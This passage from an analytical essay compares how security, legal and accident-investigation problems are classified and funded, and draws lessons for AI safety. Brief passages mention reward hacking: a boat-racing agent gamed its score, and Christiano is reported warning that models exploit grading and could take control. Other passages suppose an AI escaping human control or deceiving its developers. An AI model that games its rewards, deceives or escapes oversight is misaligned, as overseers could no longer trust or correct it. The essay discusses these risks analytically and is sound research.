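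Google was measuring its own product, and it introduced other defenses during the same years. The Rust code is also newer, so researchers have had less time to find its flaws. But a difference of several thousand times is too large for these factors alone to explain. Google had classified memory errors as a technical problem long before it used Rust, but a good remedy became practical only later. This fits the explanation that the nature of a problem determines both its label and its funding.

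Proving software correct also became practical again. In 2009 researchers at an Australian government-funded laboratory proved that the code of a small operating system kernel, seL4, did what its specification required. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Assuming 250 working days a year, each person verified fewer than two lines of code a day. That was no faster than specialists had managed in the early 1980s, though the seL4 proof was probably more demanding.

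In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change these economics. A language model can write an invalid proof, but a small program called a proof checker will reject it, and the model can try again. Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs covered the compiled code, the form of a program that the computer runs, and so went well beyond what the Orange Book had required for an A1 rating. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years.

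*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof, but length is a poor measure of value, and the properties proved were simpler than seL4's. The proofs establish that 239 test programs, which feed data into the libraries, would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of processor running Linux. A library could meet this standard and still accept a forged signature. The flaw at Equifax, which let outsiders run commands, was not a memory error.

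Most of the money behind the recent growth in formal verification came from outside security. AI companies spent billions of dollars on models for many purposes, and the models turned out to be good at writing proofs. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the number of verification startups has since soared, but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. More people are describing insecurity as a lack of proof now that proofs are easier to produce. This is closer to reverse causation, with the solution shaping how the problem is classified, than anything that happened in the 1970s, when the Air Force wanted a proof that hardly anyone could supply.

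Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described the problem as mainly organizational. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's findings that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) also blamed spending decisions, warning that "tech on the cheap" had left British organizations exposed and calling for urgent investment.

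This judgment covers only the attacks the agency had seen, and attackers have no reason to use a difficult method while easy ones work. On December 1, a week later, the NCSC announced a "step change" in AI's ability to attack computers. Two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC still advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches quickly, but now within hours. Few organizations can do that by passing emails between departments, so good practice will increasingly require software that installs patches automatically.

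The NCSC pays for both proof and good practice. It supported Proofcraft, a company that in August finished proving that the seL4 kernel prevents secrets from leaking between programs on a common type of processor (Proofcraft, 2026). Funding both makes sense because they suit different problems. A hospital with thousands of old computers needs someone to update them, while a manufacturer building a new control system can start with a proven kernel.

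### Where the parallel with AI safety fails

Funding came fastest after public emergencies. It took 34 days after the worm and 17 days after Heartbleed, compared with 13 years for the institute that Sasse directed. An accurate description of a problem could go unfunded for a long time until somebody with a budget was losing money or customers. But historians tend to remember the ideas that eventually succeeded. Other descriptions of insecurity probably attracted no funding and were never written about, so these episodes can't show how often a new classification works.

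AI safety may not be able to rely on emergencies to attract funding, as software security did. The internet recovered from the worm within days, and DARPA could then pay for a response team. If an advanced AI system escaped human control, there might be no comparable chance to recover and prepare for the next incident. Smaller incidents and tests in which models misbehave could still persuade funders, but people who worry about the worst outcomes are asking for money before the damage happens. Usable security researchers were in a somewhat similar position, although they could at least point to help desk bills.

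Classifying a problem as technical is also weaker evidence that it can be solved in AI safety than in software security. Claude could prove that a program won't crash because mathematicians can state that property exactly. Schell's generation also had an exact rule, that nobody may read a file above their clearance, but it proved incomplete because programs could leak secrets through side effects such as timing. Nobody has an equally exact definition of an honest or harmless AI model. Developers also usually can't fix a model's bad behavior by correcting a few lines of code, as OpenSSL's developers did with Heartbleed, because the behavior comes from training.

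Safety fixes may be easier to adopt in AI than in software security. Thousands of organizations had to install the Heartbleed patch, whereas a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. If they all adopted a better training method, it would reach most users without any effort from them. Models that anyone can download are an exception, since their developers can't recall the old copies. A fault in one company's management could reach as many people as a better training method, which makes organizational research on a few developers more valuable than its small number of subjects might suggest.

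The order of events also differs. The US military spent more than a decade on secure design before DARPA paid for response teams, and economists began studying the problem later still. AI safety had funding for policy research much earlier in its development. When Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown policy center in 2019, the field produced a few hundred technical papers a year at most, and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. AI safety's funders could learn from software security that technical work alone would not be enough, so they had less need to try technical remedies first.

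## What changes when a safety problem becomes a legal one

Software security also offers some of the best evidence on what happens after lawmakers treat a problem as a legal one. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state began requiring companies to tell people when someone had obtained their personal data without permission. The states adopted broadly similar laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet.

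### Why staggered laws are better evidence than a trend

Axios (2025) reported that advertisements for cybersecurity and privacy lawyers rose 41% between 2023 and 2024, while cybersecurity jobs overall fell 4%. The figures came from the recruitment company CyberSN, whose head of security attributed the rise to new federal disclosure rules and tougher enforcement by the FTC. That may be right, but advertisements for cybersecurity sales engineers also rose 26%, and a disclosure rule is an unlikely reason to hire salespeople. Something else was probably changing what employers wanted. The federal rules also applied across the country, so there were few similar companies not subject to them for comparison.

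State laws make a comparison possible. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, gives a simple example. In Colorado, where a law took effect in 2006, reports of identity theft fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people that year to 89 the next. In New Mexico, which had no such law until 2017, they rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado would otherwise have followed New Mexico's trend, the effect of its law was

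(89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −8,

or eight fewer reports per 100,000 people. Researchers call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes any lasting difference between the two states and anything that affected both equally, such as a national news story. It doesn't remove local accidents. If the police in Denver had happened to arrest a large gang of identity thieves in 2007, the law would get the credit.

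Such coincidences matter less when states adopt laws at different times. Laws took effect in eight states in 2005, 19 more in 2006 and another 17 over the next three years. Any other cause of a fall in identity theft would have to appear in each group of states at about the same time as the law.

Two problems remain. States might pass laws because identity theft is rising, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. National companies might also improve their security everywhere once the first few states act, which would make the later laws look less effective than they are.

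### Breach notification and identity theft

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used reports to the FTC from all 50 states for each half-year from 2002 to 2009, or 800 observations. In another version of the paper, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7% and set out the method in full. In simplified form, their equation for each state and half-year is

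log(reports) = β × law + state effect + period effect + other factors.

Here "law" is 1 if the state had a notification law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect controls for lasting differences between states, and the period effect controls for national changes. The other factors include income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud. The estimate of β was −0.057, with a 95% confidence interval of a 1.7% to 9.8% reduction.

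The result is less certain than that interval suggests. When Romanosky and colleagues used the rate of identity theft instead of its logarithm, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. A draft they presented in 2008 found no statistically significant effect. A trade publication took this to mean that the laws didn't work, but the blog post *Please read more carefully* objected that the data might have been too poor to show an effect. The later versions used more years of data, but the estimate has changed enough to call for some caution.

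The 5.7% drop is also hard to interpret, because Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a drop in identity theft caused by breaches but measured all reported identity theft, including theft that began with a stolen wallet. If breaches cause 35% of the total, the highest estimate they cite, the laws would have had to prevent about a sixth of breach-related theft to reduce the total by 5.7%. That is a lot to expect from notification letters, given that fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected by a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took up the free credit monitoring they were offered.

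The timing of the laws is less of a worry, because Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft adopted laws sooner. Chance also clearly played a part in California, which acted first. Murciano-Goroff (2019) recounts in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* that hackers broke into a state data center that held information about the legislators themselves, and its managers waited two months to tell them. California's bill then passed 78 to 0.

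In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) found a fall in identity theft between 2005 and 2010 but none over the whole period from 2005 to 2019. They also found no change in the number or size of breaches.

The finding about breaches is hard to interpret because a company in a state without a disclosure law can keep a breach secret. A law could make breaches rarer and disclosure more common without changing the number of reported breaches. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues chose not to study the number of breaches. Other researchers, who also used the laws' staggered adoption but followed individual companies, found a significant fall in breaches.

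Kesari examined specific provisions using synthetic control. For each state that adopted a provision, this method builds a weighted average of states without the provision that closely matches the adopting state's earlier record. The estimated effect is the difference between the state and that average after adoption.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Any notification law | −5.6% |
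| Company must also tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Company must also tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for telling consumers | −9.3% |
| Victims can sue | −3.4% |
| Encrypted data counts if the thief also got the key | −11.5% |
| Company must tell people even if it sees little risk of harm | +4.9% |

Kesari lists these averages without margins of error, and the average for time limits depends on a poor match between the real and constructed states. States also tend to copy several provisions from one another at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. Despite the 5.6% estimate, Kesari concluded that there was little evidence that the basic requirement to notify consumers had reduced identity theft.

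### What companies did with their money and staff

Identity theft is only an indirect measure of spending on security. Murciano-Goroff used a more direct one, the age of companies' web server software before and after California's breach notification law. Old versions contain known flaws, and updating them takes staff time even when the software is free. He compared Californian companies with companies elsewhere and included only businesses with local customers, such as restaurants and nursing homes, because a national retailer in Ohio would also have had Californian customers to notify.

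Among users of Apache, the most popular server software, the law made Californian companies' software about a third of a month newer. That is an improvement of 1.7% on an average age of about 19 months, or up to 2.7% depending on assumptions about companies that hid their version number. At companies with more than 250 employees, the software was about a month and a half newer. The law had no significant effect among users of Microsoft's server software, but those servers report only major versions, so many security updates would not show up in the data.

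Ten days is a small gain, though it can matter. At Equifax, attackers found the unpatched portal two days after the public warning. The study also includes only one state with a law, so any other change in California around 2003 could have produced the same result. The published margins of error probably understate this uncertainty.

Lawmakers had hoped that customers would punish careless companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) tested this at 302 stores of a US retailer and found no fall in revenue after the retailer disclosed a breach. Companies still seem to have worried about the laws. *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that after their states passed disclosure laws, companies held more cash, which helps a company survive a breach but does not prevent one. It also found that companies that suffered breaches cut investment.

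The evidence on hiring is similarly mixed. Companies subject to notification laws were more likely than others to appoint executives who specialized in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. After a breach, companies advertised for more cybersecurity workers, but they often recruited public relations staff first. Because a duty to notify the public creates public relations work, some of the money goes to public relations staff.

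### How liability creates customers

Liability can change a company's spending more directly than embarrassment can. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of a breach that would cost it $5 million and its customers $50 million, and a $1 million-a-year security program could halve that chance. If the company bears only its own losses, the program saves it an average of $250,000 a year (5% of $5 million), which is less than the program costs. If the law also makes the company compensate its customers, the average saving rises to $2.75 million a year (5% of $55 million), and the program is worth buying.

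Somebody can now sell that program, and the law doesn't specify whether it should be a firewall or a better-run security department. Classifying a problem as legal can therefore increase spending on both technical and organizational remedies, with each company choosing whichever is cheaper. Grants work differently, because money for one category is usually unavailable to the others.

Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum (2023), in *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement*, point out that breaches can severely harm customers while barely affecting the operations of the company that held the data. For example, according to figures that Romanosky and colleagues cite, a breach of more than 47 million customer records cost the retailer TJ Maxx $178 million, or less than $4 a record, and a year later its quarterly profit was up 47%.

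Insurance can strengthen or weaken this effect. In the example, an insurer that covers the full $55 million has to charge at least $5.5 million a year. With the safety program, it could charge as little as $2.75 million, so it has good reason to offer a discount for the program and pay an inspector to check that it exists. This is how start-ups that insure AI agents hope to make them safer. But an insurer that can't tell good security from bad has to charge everyone the same, and its customers then have less reason to be careful than they did before they were insured.

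Liability also has important limits for AI. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so liability gives a company worth $1 billion little more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one. Victims also have to prove their losses, and Kesari notes that American courts generally dismiss claims based on anxiety about what thieves might do with stolen data. California now lets victims of some breaches claim at least $100 without proving any loss, which makes the cost of a breach much easier to predict.

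### Europe's product laws

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A victim has to show that a product was defective and caused harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, and a failure to supply security updates can make a product defective. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court will presume that the product was defective.

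Companies will need engineers to test for defects, staff to keep records of those tests, and lawyers and expert witnesses to argue about them. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. It should therefore do more for research on whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice than on whether a hiring tool is biased.

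Claims can take years, so it is too early for any effect on spending to show up in them. Companies and insurers may have prepared in advance, but because the deadline is the same for the whole EU, there would be no comparison group within it to show whether the directive caused a rise in spending. If some countries are late in writing the directive into national law, the delay will allow the kind of staggered comparison that the American states provided.

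The 2024 Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital parts, from baby monitors to operating systems. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had a duty since September 11, 2026 to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers must then design products to be secure by default and fix flaws for as long as they support the product, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

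Manufacturers need response staff on call at weekends to meet the 24-hour rule, and security engineers and assessors to meet the later duties. Because the law specifies much of the work, its effect on hiring should be easier to detect than that of general liability. Researchers could compare manufacturers with companies that sell only online services, which are largely outside the act. Until the main duties apply, though, the comparison would mostly measure preparation for them.

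### AI companies and the law in 2026

The EU has also given AI companies more time to comply. Its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to manage risks, document their data and design the systems so that people can oversee them. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028.

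The duties will require people who can do both engineering and documentation and, for some products, independent assessors. The delay could be a useful test of whether legal duties drive hiring. If they do, companies should have slowed recruitment for high-risk compliance after the postponement, but not for duties that kept their original dates. However, one reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready, and companies may have been waiting for those standards regardless of the postponement.

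The US FTC is using the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices that it used against Equifax. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

An investigation like this first creates work for lawyers, who then need engineers to establish what a safeguard did during an incident and whether the company's public description of it was accurate. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, but the company has a reason to complain, and nobody can yet measure the effect on its spending. An inquiry into broken promises could also lead companies to make fewer promises about safety, because a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception.

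The White House has asked AI companies for organizational changes without legally requiring them. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe the accord as covering AI in general, despite its references to "super intelligence". The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

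In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on dates for introducing safety measures. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

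The accord's clearest new demand is for auditors, but it also calls for engineers to build the controls and directors who know enough to question them. Companies can meet some of the commitments with people they already employ. Several had safety teams long before the accord, so a company could form the team the accord calls for by renaming an existing one. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

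Researchers cannot measure any effect on spending until the first deadline has passed. They could then compare job advertisements from the six companies that signed with those from Microsoft and Amazon, which did not. That would be a weak test, because the companies chose whether to sign, and those already planning to hire auditors had the least reason to refuse.

### Whether legal duties produce paperwork

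Critics of legal safety duties say that companies will look for the cheapest way to show compliance, which may not make anyone safer. The Orange Book's certificates support this view, since they seem to have done little for security.

In one survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach notification letters. Kesari found that identity theft reports rose where companies had to send notices even about breaches they considered low-risk. People may have stopped reading the letters, or more people may have learned to report identity theft, although Kesari found little support for the second explanation.

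Encryption is a more troubling case, because the law did lead companies to buy technology. Many states exempted companies from notifying anyone if the stolen data was encrypted. As Murciano-Goroff notes, a 2011 study by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker found that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states with notification laws. But they found no evidence that encryption reduced publicized losses of patient data. Encryption doesn't stop an employee who already has access, and it does little if a thief also gets the key.

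Kesari's largest estimate is evidence against this objection. Identity theft reports fell by 11.5% after some states began requiring companies to give notice when thieves had taken the key along with the encrypted data. Before that, companies were exempt if the data was encrypted, even when the encryption no longer protected it. If the estimate is right, the paperwork came from a badly drafted exemption that lawmakers could fix.

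Who receives the notice also matters. Kesari estimated larger effects for notices to regulators and credit reporting agencies than for the basic notice to consumers. A regulator can investigate, and a credit reporting agency can offer to block new accounts, but a consumer has to work out what to do and find time to do it.

By that standard, the companies' AI audits would be more useful if auditors tested whether safeguards work and reported to someone who could delay a model's release. Only confirming that a safety team exists would add little, and even a critical audit is useless if nobody follows it up, as happened at Equifax.

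## Accident studies and the debate over a sociotechnical approach to AI safety

Investigators of plane crashes, hospital deaths and industrial accidents have classified failures for much longer than AI researchers have. Some researchers have studied what happens after an investigator names a cause, including whether anyone acts on it. Advocates of a sociotechnical approach to AI safety draw heavily on this work, so their case depends partly on how much anyone can learn from accidents.

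### How investigators choose causes

Many accident investigators follow a manual. In 2009 the safety researchers Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel compared the assumptions about how accidents happen in eight of these manuals. All eight treated an accident as the end of a sequence in which several factors combine, and they generally directed investigators to people, technology, organization and information. The researchers argued that such assumptions determine what investigators find, a principle they called "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". For example, an investigator whose manual omits budgets is unlikely to report a budget cut as a cause.

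This is plausible, but a comparison of manuals can't establish it. Investigators may ignore their manual or go beyond it. And since all eight manuals shared the same kind of model, the comparison included no alternative that might have led to different causes.

The same researchers then interviewed 22 Swedish investigators from fields including rail, shipping, nuclear power and healthcare. In *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), they reported that many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", meaning those with a practical remedy already available. Hutchinson, who summarized the study for safety practitioners, lists other reasons for stopping. Some investigators stopped once they had about five fixes, some recommended changes the organization was already considering, and some found it hard to examine managers who disliked criticism.

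The available remedy determines which cause the investigator reports, which is reverse causation on a small scale. For example, an investigator who knows that the company can run a training course but can't hire more staff has a reason to report a lack of training.

In *Olycksutredning och sedan* ("Accident investigation, and then?"), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the interviews, added three from air traffic control, and held nine group discussions with 32 participants. Investigators described four main kinds of resistance to their recommendations: organizations objected to the cost, didn't want to follow the rules, demanded a stronger justification, or didn't consider safety very important. Lundberg and colleagues pointed out that an investigation can examine every kind of factor and still have a lopsided effect if the organization accepts only some kinds of remedy.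 Interviews like these can't establish how often that happens, but investigators have little reason to claim falsely that their own reports were ignored.

Three organizations investigated a death in a Swedish hospital, which allowed a rarer comparison. In October 2010 a patient recovering from heart valve surgery was moved to another intensive care unit when beds ran short. Staff connected a heart monitor but did not set it up correctly for the patient's pacemaker, and that night a nurse found the patient lifeless. The hospital investigated for 4 months and wrote a 14-page report. The national health regulator took 24 months and wrote 18 pages. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which usually deals with transport accidents and similar events, took 33 months and wrote 81 pages.

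*One event, three investigations* (Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson, 2017) compares how three bodies investigated a patient's death. All three placed the causes inside the hospital and in roughly the last six hours of the patient's life, although Wrigstad and colleagues had expected that bodies with such different roles might find different causes. The investigators pointed to the hurried handover, the lack of a routine for patients moved between units, and the staff's use of the monitor. None named a cause outside the hospital, such as a national shortage of intensive care beds. The accident authority noted that 17 events involving heart monitoring had been reported in the same unit between 2006 and 2012, and that the monitor's manual was 366 pages long. But the manufacturer found no defect in the monitor, and the investigators did not study how the staff and the monitor worked together.

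The hospital's investigators and the accident authority agreed on the causes but recommended different remedies because they had authority over different people. The hospital proposed changes to procedures and staff behavior. The accident authority can by law address its recommendations only to regulators, so it asked the regulator to make sure that hospitals managed safety systematically.

The agreement on causes is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later investigators could start from the hospital's account. But *Incident investigations by the regulatory authority of Swedish healthcare* (2015) found the same narrow focus in two decades of the regulator's work and linked it to the regulator's structure.

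### What NASA paid for after Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. During re-entry, hot air passed through the damaged heat shield and melted the wing's aluminum structure.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gave as much weight to NASA's history and culture as to the foam strike that physically caused the accident. In *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the report, the board explained that when investigators stop at a technical flaw and one person's mistake, managers fix the flaw, replace or retrain the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the problem. The board criticized NASA's schedule pressure, its weak safety organization and its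 habit of tolerating unexpected behavior in the hardware. It also blamed tight funding, since the shuttle program had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade.

A board with great authority had therefore officially classified the Columbia accident as both technical and organizational. Its 29 recommendations covered both causes, as Warwick reported, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before a shuttle could fly again. GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2004) describes those 15 as mainly addressing the physical causes. It also reproduces NASA's estimate that returning to flight would cost $2.2 billion through 2009. NASA had divided only the first $1.15 billion by activity, and the table groups some of NASA's categories.

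| Activity, 2003–2005 | $ million |
|---|---|
| System integration, verification and engine assessment | 244 |
| Fuel tank | 219 |
| Inspecting and repairing the heat shield in orbit | 218 |
| Other inspection, strengthening and certification of the shuttle | 213 |
| Extra workforce for the shuttle and ground operations | 110 |
| Cameras to film the launch | 106 |
| Booster rockets | 35 |
| Outside oversight group | 4 |

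NASA planned to spend about a third of 1% of this money on the outside group that checked its progress, and the estimate has no line item for reforming the organization. The group's expected cost later rose to $6 million, mainly because technical delays prolonged its work, according to *Launch Delays Cost NASA Extra $4 Million for Shuttle Oversight Board*.

A small share of the budget doesn't prove neglect. New hardware is expensive, while changing who reports to whom costs little, as at Equifax. NASA could also have paid for reforms from other budgets. The estimate was rough, since NASA's review board had fully approved only 29% of it. But one clear reason for the imbalance is that the board required mostly physical repairs before NASA could fly. Engineers can finish and test a new part before a launch date, whereas nobody can certify by then that a culture has changed. In this case, the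 requirement seems to have influenced spending more than the classification of the problem did.

NASA administrator Sean O'Keefe promised that the agency's new independent Engineering and Safety Center would have the authority to influence any mission directly, according to SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Independent Engineering and Safety Center*. The center soon had trouble using that authority. NASA was developing more than 20 computer models to assess risks such as falling debris, and Ralph Roe of the center formally asked for a pause to evaluate them. NASA ignored the request, although limited reviews followed.

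In the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (2005), seven members of the outside oversight group, including Daniel Crippen, went beyond its formal task, which was to assess the 15 required changes. They thought NASA's leaders had concentrated on those changes and missed the organizational failings behind them. At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager remarked that items no longer had to be certified to fly, and nobody in the room objected.

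Crippen and colleagues also criticized how NASA chose its technical work. NASA already had a list of hardware risks and planned upgrades, but it accepted the board's recommendations without comparing them with that list. Controlling costs better might have left money for dangers unrelated to foam. An investigation can therefore also distort spending within the technical category, because it draws attention to whatever caused the last accident. The seven acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight, though they wrote before the next launch.

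That launch, in July 2005, supported their doubts about the repairs. The fuel tank shed another large piece of foam, which missed the shuttle, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. The shuttles then flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

All 22 shuttle flights after Columbia returned safely, but that is too few flights to credit the repairs, the reforms or both. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, there would still have been about a two-in-three chance of all 22 returning safely.

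Columbia was also the second accident of this kind. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission identified a failed rubber seal and a series of management failures. NASA redesigned the booster joint in 32 months and set up a headquarters safety office, but did not give the office the direct authority the commission had recommended. By 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, schedule pressure and a silent safety program had returned. After both accidents, official investigations identified organizational causes, but NASA carried out the engineering changes more fully than it transferred authority over safety.

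An independent safety office also needs money every year, long after a repair is finished. According to notes on NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, the proposed budget would cut technical oversight funding from $196.1 million in 2024 to $69.6 million in 2026 and shrink the center created after the Columbia accident. Anyone who funds an organizational remedy can expect later managers to see it as a cost, especially if it has worked and nothing has gone wrong recently.

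### What accidents can prove

Accident studies select cases where something went wrong, so investigators can easily mistake a common condition for a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 companies rush their work, and accidents happen at eight of those 80 and at two of the other 20. An investigator who visits only the ten companies that had accidents would find rushed work at 80% of them and might blame it. But the accident rate is 10% in both groups, so rushing makes no difference. The investigator would need to visit companies without accidents to find this out.

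Hindsight adds to the problem. After a disaster, investigators know which warning was right and can trace it through the organization, but managers had received it among many others, most of which probably led to nothing.

The classification of a single accident can also change. In 1986 an international group of nuclear safety experts, relying largely on Soviet accounts, put most of the blame for the Chernobyl disaster on the reactor's operators. In 1992 the group revised its report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design, including control rods that could briefly increase the power when operators inserted them. Other writers have cited Chernobyl as an example of production pressure and secrecy. All of these factors probably contributed, so people can cite the same accident to justify funding almost any kind of safety work.

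Accident studies can show how a failure happens, and a single case can refute a general claim. The Challenger and Columbia accidents together refute the idea that an organization will reform once an authoritative body has told it to. But a funder can't learn from accident studies how much safer an AI company would become if it gave its safety staff a veto.

### The argument from real incidents

Researchers have nevertheless used accidents to argue that AI safety is defined too narrowly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, makes an early version of this argument. It responds to a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, which listed five technical research problems, including how to stop a system from earning reward without doing what its designers intended.

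Raji and Dobbe argue that the field describes an accident as a departure from what a system's designers intended, and that this technical vocabulary covers only part of what went wrong in real incidents. They conclude that researchers need a sociotechnical description to understand why safety measures fail or succeed. Their evidence is a set of cases, which is enough to show that the technical vocabulary is incomplete but not what share of harm it misses.

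In 2018, for example, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It also found that the safety driver, whom prosecutors later charged, had been looking at a phone, that Uber had not assessed its risks properly, and that Arizona had not supervised the tests closely enough.

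Technical, organizational and legal remedies were all relevant. Better supervision of the driver or stricter state regulation might have prevented this death. But a self-driving car that can't recognize a person outside a crosswalk also needs better software, however well the company manages its drivers. Raji and Dobbe want to expand the technical vocabulary rather than abandon it, so their conclusion is compatible with both technical and non-technical remedies.

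### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it, and that a model often lacks the information needed to determine which. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for instance, has no information about whether the user will send it to willing customers or use it to steal passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with few exceptions, nobody can judge safety by examining a model alone, and that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model.

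The email example supports the conclusion well for misuse. A funder who accepted that conclusion should spend some of the money for training models to refuse requests on email filters and other defenses instead. Both are kinds of engineering, so a funder who assumed that everything outside the model was organizational or legal would overlook a great deal of useful technical work.

The claim is weaker for failures that begin in training. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program circled in a lagoon and kept hitting the same targets. Its boat crashed and caught fire, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The program had learned this strategy because it earned points, without anyone misusing the program or any particular setting causing the behavior.

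At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned that AI systems might well take control from people within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading.

A sociotechnical researcher could rightly reply that people at a company chose the score and decided how quickly to train. Less competitive pressure would give them more time to notice a problem. But they would still need a score that a capable model can't game, and nobody has a general method for designing one. The remedy has to change what the model learns, so this is mainly a technical problem even if commercial pressure made it worse.

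Narayanan and Kapoor's position holds in a modified form. If a model behaves badly in almost every setting, that tendency is a property of the model, but the amount of harm still depends on what people let it control. A model that exploits flaws in how it is graded can do little damage in a racing game, but much more if a company lets it run experiments or supervise other models.

### Who decides what counts as safe

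In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), an editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson focus more on authority than on accidents. They argue that someone has to decide which risks matter and whose values an AI system should follow, and that technical skill doesn't entitle researchers to make those decisions for everyone. A technically well-aligned system could also serve a powerful owner at other people's expense. They conclude that only a sociotechnical approach can limit the dangers of advanced AI.

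The editorial's first point needs no experiment, because measuring a model cannot settle whose values it should follow. Its use of the word "only" needs more support than such a short piece can give. If a model deceives everyone, including its developer, people with very different values would have reason to pay for the same repair.

Data & Society, a research institute in New York, based its advice to governments on a similar view. In its policy brief *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), Brian Chen and Jacob Metcalf argue that an AI system's effects depend on how people and institutions use it, so policymakers can't assess them by studying the technology alone. Chen and Metcalf conclude that governments need expertise in social research as well as engineering. If governments accepted this argument, it would affect whom they hire and who receives their grants.

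A program officer might still struggle to use the sociotechnical approach to decide what to fund. If everything that affects an AI system is part of the problem, a sociotechnical grant could pay for almost anything, from interviews with nurses to a study of international trade. Applicants would also have good reason to add the word "sociotechnical" to projects they had already planned. The publication counts showed that language technology papers with a sociotechnical focus have mostly concerned model outputs.

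However, a broad idea can produce narrow projects. Britain's AI institute selected 20 of them for its systemic safety program. A funder could ask whether safety staff at AI companies ever delay a release, or whether engineers report more problems when someone outside their team receives the reports. These questions are at least as specific as many in technical research. A funder would do better to advertise them than to ask for "sociotechnical" proposals, because people may understand that term differently.

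### Lessons from past disasters

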